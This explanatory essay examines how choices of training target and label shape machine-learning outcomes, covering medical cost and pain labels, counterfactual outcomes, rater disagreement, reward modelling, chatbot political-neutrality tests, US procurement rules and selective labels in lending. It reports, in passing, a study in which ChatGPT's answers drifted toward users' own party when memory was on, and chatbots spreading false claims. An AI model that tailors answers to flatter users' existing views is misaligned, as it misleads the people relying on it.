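Some of the researchers from the cost study later used such pairs to investigate why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than others. Black patients in their data reported pain that was 10.6 points worse on average on a 100-point scale. Among patients whose X-rays had the same standard grade for arthritis, the gap was still 9.7 points. The grading system's developers worked with white British populations decades ago, so it could have missed physical causes of pain that matter more in other groups.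 A doctor relying on these grades might conclude that most of the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people to predict the pain that each person reported, then tested it on 1,295 others. Among people with the same predicted pain, the racial gap fell to 6.1 points. The network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent of the gap (95 per cent confidence interval, 33 to 56), compared with 9 per cent for the standard grades. Its predictions also correlated with pain within racial groups, so it was not simply inferring race from the image. The make-up of the training data mattered as well as the label. Networks trained on a diverse sample reduced the gap by an average of 4.9 times as much as the standard grades did, compared with 2.3 times as much for a network trained without any Black patients.

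The images evidently contain signs of pain that the grades leave out, though the researchers could not identify them. The network's predictions accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between people, compared with 10 per cent for the grades. In a simulated rule for knee surgery, replacing the grades with the network's predictions raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11 to 22 per cent. Nobody knows whether surgery would have relieved those patients' pain. A hospital that wanted to predict the benefit of an operation would need a label other than the grades or pain.

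### The right outcome under the wrong conditions

In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana helped build models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to send home with antibiotics. The label was whether the patient died, which left little room for dispute. But one model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

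The pattern in the data was real. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and that doctors considered them at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment cut their death rate. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have taken away the care that made them look safe. A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, but the team chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can read and correct.

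Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to argue that perfect labels can still miss the target. Nobody had miscounted the deaths. But the labels recorded what happened to patients under the care they actually received, and the doctors wanted a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if everyone had received the same care. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatics with pneumonia die under their usual intensive treatment, and that 20 per cent would die if sent home. With Y for the recorded outcome (1 for death) and Y(home) for the outcome if the patient goes home:

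E[Y | asthma] = 0.05

E[Y(home) | asthma] = 0.20

A model that predicts 5 per cent matches the records exactly, but its prediction is 15 percentage points below the figure needed for the decision. As with the arrest records, more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

The same difficulty arises outside medicine, where past decisions have also affected the outcomes on record. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms of it. An agency that offers help, such as tutoring or a child welfare service, wants to know what would happen to someone who did not get it, while a lender wants to know what would happen if it granted the loan.

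Tal looks for a remedy in metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal and correct for it. Tal wants developers of medical models to state the conditions under which they define the target, estimate how far actual practice departs from those conditions, and report accuracy with a margin for what remains unknown.

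This is good advice, but it is harder for doctors to follow than for physicists. A physicist can vary the density of the atoms in a clock and see what changes, while a doctor cannot withhold treatment from asthmatics to find out how many would die. Estimates of counterfactual outcomes therefore usually have to rely on assumptions about why some patients got more care than others. "The same care" is also ambiguous, since patients might rank differently if all of them went home than if all of them went to intensive care. Tal accepts that doctors may need several counterfactual predictions, and that patients, doctors, administrators and insurers may specify the target in conflicting ways.

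Tal uses "target specification bias" to mean the difference between what accurate labels would record and what the decision-maker wants to know. This includes using cost as a stand-in for illness, but not errors in the labels, such as a diagnosis that a test missed. The "target variable bias" of Guerdan and colleagues is broader and has five sources: errors in measuring the outcome, effects of past decisions on the outcome, selective labels, selection bias (when people's characteristics influenced which past decision they received) and confounding (when unrecorded facts influenced both the decision and the outcome). Their list is more useful to a developer who wants to catch everything that could go wrong, but it combines problems with what the labels record and problems with whose outcomes are recorded. The term "target mismatch" covers Tal's cases and faulty labels, but not missing outcomes,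 which are treated as a separate problem.

### Mistakes and disagreements

Some target mismatches are plain mistakes. In the pneumonia project, the records made asthmatics look safe to send home because intensive care had saved their lives. No doctor wants to send them home for that reason. The doctors and computer scientists had the same aim, and they agreed about what was wrong once they understood how the records had come about.

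Even so, the label was wrong only for that use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the same kind of model good for health insurers, though it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer forecasting outcomes under existing care doesn't need to know what would happen to asthmatics at home.

The cost label is harder to classify. Obermeyer and colleagues consider it reasonable on its face, because these programmes are partly meant to save money. A manager who cares about savings and a doctor who cares about illness could prefer different labels from the three in the table, but evidence can settle part of their disagreement. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while they increase spending on primary care. So even the manager should prefer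 avoidable costs to total costs, which would raise the Black share of those selected from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. Whether to use chronic conditions as the label instead, which would raise the share to 26.7 per cent, depends on how much the hospital values health apart from savings, and more data on costs cannot settle that.

In other cases, the measurements may be accurate and people disagree only about the aim. Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which US colleges predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A college can split one poor student's full scholarship of $20,000 a year into $5,000 discounts for four richer students, who each pay the remaining $15,000. Over four years, the college collects 4 × 4 × $15,000 = $240,000 from them. An accurate model of how applicants respond to discounts suits this plan, but someone who wants the most diverse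 class that will graduate at a given rate needs a model that predicts a different outcome.

Hiring can involve both mismeasurement and disagreement about what to measure. Passi and Barocas describe an employer who wants "good" sales staff and settles for predicting sales figures, which are easy to monitor. If some employees sold more because a manager gave them the richest territory, the figures mismeasure ability, and everyone involved should want to correct them. If the employer and the staff disagree about whether a good colleague sells the most or trains the newcomers, correcting the figures won't resolve the disagreement. A practical way to distinguish the two problems is to explain to everyone how the records were produced and see whether they still want different labels.

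### Is a flawed label better than no model?

A defender of these models can reply that human decisions are flawed too, so a model with an imperfect label may still be an improvement. The maker of the cost algorithm called the study's conclusions misleading in a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, saying that the cost model was "just one of many data elements" and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most.

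Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3 per cent of the sample, with groups of the same size that they selected in other ways:

| Method of selection | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
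| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Selecting patients by predicted cost would have enrolled sicker patients than the program actually did, which gives the defender some support, though it would also have enrolled slightly fewer Black patients. But actual enrolment reflected more than human judgment. The algorithm's scores determined which patients the doctors reviewed, and administrative factors such as the location of a patient's clinic affected who could join.

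The evidence gives less support to the maker's appeal to doctors' knowledge. The patients who enrolled had no more chronic illness than a random draw from patients with similar scores, and the difference between the two groups in the share of Black patients was small enough to be due to chance. The doctors may have considered things missing from the records, such as whether a patient was willing to take part.

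Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge broader evidence that statistical predictions outperform experts in many tasks, but they point out that researchers usually judge decisions by both people and models against the recorded label. When a doctor picks a very sick patient whose care will cost little, a test based on cost counts that as an error, although the doctor may have understood the programme's aim better than its developers did. Such a test favours the model whenever the expert is pursuing something that the label leaves out. A fairer comparison would use a separate measure of need. Even if the cost model did better than the doctors on that measure, the hospital would have no reason to keep the cost label, because the model trained on health reached more than twice as much chronic illness as actual enrolment, and well over one and a half times as much as the cost model.

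## What should a model learn when people disagree about the right answer?

A hospital that trains a model to predict cost can still check the predictions against its patients' illnesses, but many training tasks have no such check. People with the same facts disagree about whether a joke is offensive, which of two chatbot answers is better, or whether a reply about abortion is balanced. A developer then has several candidates for T*, the quantity the decision-maker means, and has to pick one or combine them.

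### Turning many opinions into one label

Companies that run online forums use models to find toxic posts, which are so rude or hateful that they may drive other people away. To make training data, a company pays several people to label each post and usually records the label that most of them chose. This practice assumes that each example has a single true label, an assumption that has long dominated machine learning, according to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025). If the assumption holds, a rater in the minority has probably made a mistake, and the vote removes it.

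If the raters genuinely disagree, a majority vote removes the minority's opinion. Suppose 42 per cent of a forum's users would call a certain post toxic. If all the users voted, the label would be 0, for "not toxic", the same as for a post that nobody minds. If the same 42 per cent lose every such vote, the model learns nothing about what they object to, however many posts it is trained on. The label 0 is correct as a record of majority opinion, but it is 42 percentage points too low as an estimate of the share of users who object.

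Real panels are much smaller, so chance plays a part too. With three raters drawn at random from the users, the probability that at least two call this post toxic is:

3 × 0.42² × 0.58 + 0.42³ ≈ 0.38

The label would therefore come out as "toxic" more than a third of the time.

Labels can also depend on whom the company hires to rate the posts. In two online studies for *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2021) asked people of varied backgrounds and politics to rate posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English or vulgarity. Raters who were more conservative or scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call the anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. In a case study, the scores of a popular toxicity detector reflected only some of these outlooks. These associations do not prove that beliefs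 caused the ratings, but a developer does not need to know the cause to tell whether a different panel would produce different labels.

Beliefs and identity do not explain all disagreement. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studies a task in which raters name the unstated link between two passages, such as cause or contrast. Raters disagree on this task, but researchers have not linked their differences to demographic factors. Some raters misread the text, and the paper uses annotations of the cues behind each label to estimate how much of the variation came from such errors. The same distinction matters when raters label toxic posts. Taking a vote is a sensible way to overrule a rater who missed a joke, but a rater who understood the joke and was hurt by it has made no error for the vote to correct.

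### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can instead use a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer (0.42 for the post above). A model that minimizes squared error then learns to predict that share, because m(x), the average recorded outcome, is now the average opinion. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third contest for models that learn from disagreement.

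*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* reports that recent studies have consistently found advantages in training on the spread of labels (soft labels) over training on majority labels. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) lists stereotypes, misogyny and abusive language among the subjects where soft labels work particularly well. The scoring method may explain part of the advantage, since a model that has learned the spread of answers will do better when researchers score it on that spread.

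Soft labels require each rater's individual answer, which few older datasets include, as *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out. Developers could ask a language model to fill in the missing answers. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that in studies of this approach, the models only partly reproduced human disagreement, and the results varied from model to model.

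A moderator still has to remove the post or leave it up. The post stays up with a cut-off of 0.5 and comes down with a cut-off of 0.3. Using a soft label postpones that decision until someone chooses the cut-off, which other people can see and argue about.

It also counts every rater equally, which is a choice in itself. Some newer models take in a code for the individual rater, or the rater's age, sex and so on, and predict how that person would label a text. A developer can then decide explicitly whose judgment counts. Suppose a fifth of the forum's users belong to the group that the post mocks, and 90 per cent of them call it toxic, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else:

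| Whose judgment counts | Calculation | Share calling the post toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Every user equally | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 | 42% |
| Both groups equally | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 60% |
| Only the group that the post mocks | 0.9 | 90% |

With a cut-off at half, the post stays up under the first rule and comes down under the others, even though people's judgments of it are the same. The mocked group may deserve extra weight because its members bear the harm and may recognize insults that outsiders miss. But someone has to decide who belongs to the group, and one in ten of its members disagrees with the majority. A developer who takes a simple vote to avoid the question still gives each group a weight, which depends on how many of its members happened to sign up for the labelling job.

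### Training chatbots on comparisons

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Developers therefore show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They commonly use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores should make the raters' choices as likely as possible under this formula:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

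The developers then adjust the chatbot so that it produces answers with higher scores.

Now suppose 60 per cent of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 5. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The formula gives A a score that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the chatbot towards A. But the average values favour B:

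A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

The raters could report which answer they preferred but not how strongly. If the minority had valued B at 500, the training data would have been the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways that the model's data doesn't capture, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an option gets one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

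With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, it can overturn a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The average points are:

A: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

C: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B wins, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B. A would have won if C had been left out, even though C is nobody's favourite. The outcome therefore depends on which answers the developer happened to include in the comparisons.

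Siththaranjan and colleagues write both ways of ranking as an average over raters, with u for the value that a rater places on an answer:

score = average of g(u)

For average value, g(u) is u, while for the Borda count it is the share of all the alternatives' values that lie below u. If those values follow a bell curve, g is S-shaped and flattens at both ends, so an answer that is wonderful for someone gets little more credit than one that is good. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, preference learning gave too little weight to low-income students, a minority who cared a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants (US federal aid for poorer students).

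Real comparisons carry some information about how strongly people feel, because people who care little choose less consistently. Suppose each rater's choices follow the formula above, with the rater's own values in place of r. The majority then picks A about 73 per cent of the time, and the minority picks B more than 99 per cent of the time. A's overall share falls to about 44 per cent, and B wins. But this correction is limited, because a rater can't choose B more than 100 per cent of the time, however strongly they prefer it. If the minority shrinks to 20 per cent, B still has the higher average value (1.0 against 0.8), but A wins 59 per cent of comparisons.

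Whether the voting rule is a defect depends on what the developer wants to measure. Average value makes sense only if one person's 5 means the same as another's, and there is no accepted way to check that. Raters who give numbers can also exaggerate to get their way. Someone who thinks each person should count once, however strongly they feel, may accept a rule that ignores intensity, but the low-income students have good reason to object. Developers who train on comparisons have taken a side in this old dispute about voting, perhaps without knowing it.

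If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it can give each the answer it prefers, and the average value rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. This works well for students who need a grant, but in politics the same approach could mean telling people what they already believe.

There is some evidence of a small shift of that kind. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five US states put the same questions to their own accounts shortly before the 2026 midterms, with memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote (2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice), so the difference seems to come from what the answers emphasized. The researchers call these results preliminary.

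### Disagreement about facts

People can disagree about a question that has a right answer. If supporters of two parties give different figures for last year's murder rate, at least one side is wrong, and a model that learned the spread of their answers would learn errors. On questions like this, more evidence can make the label more accurate.

Many political questions are partly about facts and partly about values. People who disagree about the death penalty may disagree about whether it deters murder, which is a factual question even if the evidence is weak, or about whether a state may kill a murderer even if doing so deters nobody. A chatbot can report the evidence on deterrence, including how uncertain it is, and then set out the main moral positions.

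In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues that chatbots should state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming and explain the trade-offs when a question depends on competing values. Hall warns against answers like one from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm, and Gemini left the decision to the individual.

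Moral realists believe that moral questions have true answers, even when people disagree about them. They would say that slavery was wrong even in societies where most free people approved of it. But opposing sides in a moral dispute rarely accept a common way to find out who is right, as they might accept a count of murders in a dispute about the murder rate. A developer who trains a model to give the right moral answer is therefore relying on someone's moral judgment, which may be correct.

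Some evaluations now sort prompts before they judge the replies. *NewsBench* (2026) has separate standards for factual, directed, loaded, normative and open-ended prompts. Experts based these standards on norms from journalism, government and political institutions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses a flowchart of such rules to reach a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality", and does not claim that its definitions are the only or best ones. People can also disagree about how to sort a prompt. "How have the tariffs affected the country?" looks factual, but anyone who answers it has to decide whether to begin with prices, factory jobs or government revenue.

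### Where is the neutral point?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that no chatbot can be entirely neutral. A moderate view halfway between left and right is itself a political position, and a model can't become neutral by staying out of the matter either. Some answers are still less slanted than others, and the paper suggests ways to approximate neutrality. Each approximation needs a zero point from which to measure slant, and researchers have chosen very different ones.

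OpenAI judges political bias by its own rules. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. It also wrote reference answers that follow its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its chatbots should behave. One of its models, GPT-5 thinking, then scored replies from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

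The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and about 30 per cent lower for the GPT-5 models. The models were less objective when answering strongly charged liberal questions than strongly charged conservative ones. OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero either.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal 10 per cent of the political ones.

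Anthropic considers a model neutral if it treats opposing requests equally. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to argue for each side of a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both replies showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the other models with one, and it had found that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

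Both companies had their own models do the grading, and Hall objects that students do not mark their own exams. Anthropic checked its grader and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. But models that agree may share the same slant. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models that classified news articles often called neutral ones left-leaning. They correctly recognized 19.2 per cent of far-left content and only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. Classifying an article is a different task from comparing two essays, so this result is a reason to be suspicious of automated graders but does not refute Anthropic's scores.

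Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the public's judgment to define neutrality. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 people in the United States whether the replies leaned left or right. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people found the replies less biased and better.

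In a later round, in late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Yet Grok 4 came second in Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Both findings can be true, even if they concern the same version of Grok, because a model may write equally good essays for and against gun control and still lean to one side when asked whether the country needs stricter gun laws.

Hall acknowledges that letting the public set the zero point for slant has weaknesses. A true statement can look slanted, and a chatbot that aims at the middle of current opinion may reinforce the status quo. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead groups people by their position on the issue, not by party alone, and looks for replies that people on opposing sides approve of. A refusal may have no slant, but it would do badly on this test because it helps nobody.

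The political middle also differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that compared about 148,000 texts by six models with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's criteria to prompts in several languages and finds that a model's neutrality also depends on the language of the prompt.

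Since each test has a different zero point, a model can pass any one of them and still give somebody a fair reason to complain:

| Test | Neutral point | What could pass and still draw a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's own rules and model answers | A reply that shares the company's blind spots |
| Anthropic | Equally good help for both sides | Two equally persuasive essays, one for a false claim |
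| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | No slant in the eyes of the average American rater | A reply that omits an unwelcome fact |
| *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* | Approval from people on opposing sides | A vague reply that nobody minds |
| Chalmers | The middle of Swedish party politics | A reply that repeats an error all the parties share |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | The same user's answers with memory off | A chatbot that is slanted for everyone alike |

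### An order to buy unbiased AI

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump issued in July 2025, allows US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and objective and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

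The two principles roughly follow the division between factual and evaluative questions, but the order gives no test for telling these questions apart and doesn't define a neutral position. It gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts involved. Whether employers unconsciously discriminate is at least partly a factual question, so a developer could find that the two principles conflict. The word "intentionally" also excludes unintended slant, which can come from the raters a company hired or the text it filtered out of the training data.

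In practice, the order has worked largely as a disclosure rule. Vendors can satisfy the second principle by revealing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those that use paired political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

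In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Agencies had continued to use Grok widely after a coalition that included Hickok's organization complained about its false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and responses that appeared to question the Holocaust death toll.

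The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft repeated the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, but the June draft dropped it, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In August, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organizations urged the agency to remove the principles. They argued that if the government could test models against undefined standards, it could press developers to suit the politics of whoever was in power.

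The final clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to come (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). It no longer includes the ban on partisan judgments or most of the references to "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

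Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the groups that had objected in August, replied that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. The clause now resembles the truth-seeking principle much more than the neutrality principle. Truth-seeking is probably easier to enforce, but officials still have to decide what counts as ideological when they run a test.

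### Pictures of a profession

The order's first example of bias is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers and the Pope. Requests for images of those figures have a factual answer, but a request for "an aerospace engineer" does not, because it doesn't specify who the person is.

By Danks and London's employment figures, a generator that matched the current share of women among engineers would show about 8 women in 100 pictures. One designed to show equal numbers of women and men would show 50, and one that always drew the most typical engineer would show none. This last generator has the same effect as majority voting on labels, because it turns a large majority into a unanimous one. It would misrepresent the profession even by the standard of someone who wants pictures to match the world as it is.

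The choice between 8 and 50 depends on what the pictures are for. An economist illustrating a report on today's workforce may want current shares, though the designer must still choose a country and a year. A teacher making a careers poster may want equal shares, so that girls don't think the job is closed to them. The program can satisfy both by following their requests, if they say what they want. For users who type only "an aerospace engineer", the developer has to set a default or have the program ask.

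The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of the ideology it condemns, but it does not define unmanipulated representation. A developer might use each group's share of the training pictures as the baseline, but that share depends on which photographs people posted online and which the developer kept. The budget office told agencies to use its guidance for image tools "where practicable", but did not specify whether the baseline should be current real-world shares, equal shares or the shares in the training data.

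## How do data preparation choices settle contested questions?

Once a developer has chosen an outcome to predict and decided whose judgment counts as the right answer, somebody still has to turn raw records into training data. Some records have blanks, some are very old, and for some people the outcome is missing altogether. Much of what goes wrong here is ordinary statistical error, which better work can reduce. But each step also involves a question that better work leaves open:

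| Step | Error that better work can reduce | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Handling missing outcomes | Wrong guesses about people whom a bank or court turned down | Who should bear the cost of finding out? |
| Filling in blanks | A group that shrinks, or looks richer than it is | Which kind of unfairness matters most? |
| Drawing cut-offs and categories | Findings that hold at only one cut-off | What counts as a high income, and which groups should we compare? |
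| Limiting how far back records go | Old facts that no longer predict anything | When should a past failure stop counting? |
| Filtering text | Scores that depend on a page's length or layout | What sort of writing should a model learn from? |

### Outcomes that nobody saw

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty, using bail as its example.

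D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering missing outcome data as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved someone the model would have refused, the company could use repayment records to check whether the model's stricter decision was right. When the officer had refused someone the model would have approved, there was no loan, so the company couldn't tell whether the model's more lenient decision was right.

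Suppose a bank lends to 60 per cent of the applicants with a certain file, and 10 per cent of those borrowers default. Write q for the share of the refused applicants who would have defaulted. The default rate for everyone with that file is then:

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × q

This comes to 6 per cent if q is zero and 46 per cent if q is one. The bank's records fit every value in between, so anyone who fills in the missing outcomes has to assume something about q:

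- If the refused applicants are just like the accepted ones with the same file, q is 10 per cent, and so is the overall rate. This fails if loan officers noticed something that the file leaves out.
- If every refusal was correct, q is 100 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues describe the pretrial version, in which an analyst assumes that people of a kind whom judges never released would all have committed crimes. They consider such assumptions convenient but unlikely to hold.
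- If the refused applicants are at most twice as likely to default as the accepted ones, and no less likely, the overall rate is between 10 and 14 per cent.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a more limited reliance on past decisions, in which analysts fill in a missing outcome as bad only where several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. This guards against one decision-maker's eccentric judgments, but not against a prejudice that all of them share.

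De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) write in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the decision-makers knew nothing beyond the file. One difficulty is that judges may never have released anyone with a certain kind of record, which leaves no similar person whose outcome could be used in place of the missing one.

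An assumption made in preparing data is easy to mistake for a finding. *AI-BAAM* (2025) applied a credit model for small Malaysian businesses, trained only on approved applicants, to 264 rejected ones. None scored as low-risk, and the paper concluded that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model's scores are consistent with the earlier decisions, not that either is correct.

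Researchers can measure how much lending decisions depend on what is assumed about applicants who did not get a loan. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, used 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third ended in a loan, and 2 per cent of those loans defaulted within five months. One score treated the remaining applicants as no riskier than borrowers with the same details, while a more cautious score allowed for them being up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the safest third, switching from one score to the other would reverse its decision on 10.1 per cent of all applications.

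Judgments about fairness also depend on what is assumed about applicants who didn't get a loan. Among the loans that the bank made, the usual score had a mean squared error 24.2 per cent larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. Rambachan and colleagues calculated that this gap could disappear across all applications only if those without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. This threshold is more useful than a single estimate of the missing outcomes, because people who know lending can debate whether 1.69 is plausible. Some comparisons avoid the problem, such as how many people in each group a bank accepts, which can be counted without knowing who would default. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets that measure aside for this reason.

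The same paper distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that occur only if someone is accepted. A patient whose doctor ordered no test either had a heart attack or did not, and later medical records may reveal which. A refused loan applicant has no repayment record anywhere. The bank could estimate q directly, instead of assuming it, by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Some of them would end up with debts they couldn't pay, and the bank would lose money on those loans. The equivalent experiment in a court would release people whom judges consider dangerous. Researchers can sometimes instead compare defendants randomly assigned to stricter and more lenient judges, but that reveals little about defendants whom every judge would detain.

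### Blanks in the records

Suppose a bank has complete outcomes for 1,000 borrowers, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, but has no income on file for 5 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. The simplest remedy is to drop the incomplete records, which leaves 760 people from A and 140 from B. Group B's share of the data falls from 20 per cent to 15.6 per cent (140 ÷ 900).

The developer can restore the balance by counting each remaining record from B 200 ÷ 140 ≈ 1.43 times, and each from A about 1.05 times. Whether this is enough depends on why the incomes are missing. Say that half of group B repaid:

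| Who has blanks in group B | Repaid, among complete records | Estimated repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 who repaid and 30 who defaulted | 70 of 140 | 50% |
| 15 who repaid and 45 who defaulted | 85 of 140 | 61% |
| 45 who repaid and 15 who defaulted | 55 of 140 | 39% |

In the first row, the only drawback is a smaller sample, which raises the standard error from about 3.5 to 4.2 points. In the other rows, the estimate is wrong by 11 points, and weighting the records does not help because it gives more weight to the same unrepresentative people. The last row could happen if the reliable borrowers in group B often worked for cash and had no payslips.

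Filling the blanks with an average can also distort the data. If recorded incomes average $50,000 in A and $30,000 in B, the average over the 900 complete records is about $46,900. Giving that figure to the 60 people in B with blanks raises their group's average to about $35,100. If their true incomes resemble those of the rest of B, the bank overestimates the group's average income by about $5,100. Using B's own average would avoid this error, but the developer would have to use group membership, which the law or the bank's rules may discourage.

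*Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) tests common ways of repairing data on five data sets about income, credit and heart disease. Values were missing more often in the disadvantaged group in four of the six comparisons by sex, race or age. The researchers then trained and evaluated 26,400 models, with and without automated cleaning. For missing values, they compared models trained on filled-in records with models trained after dropping incomplete records.

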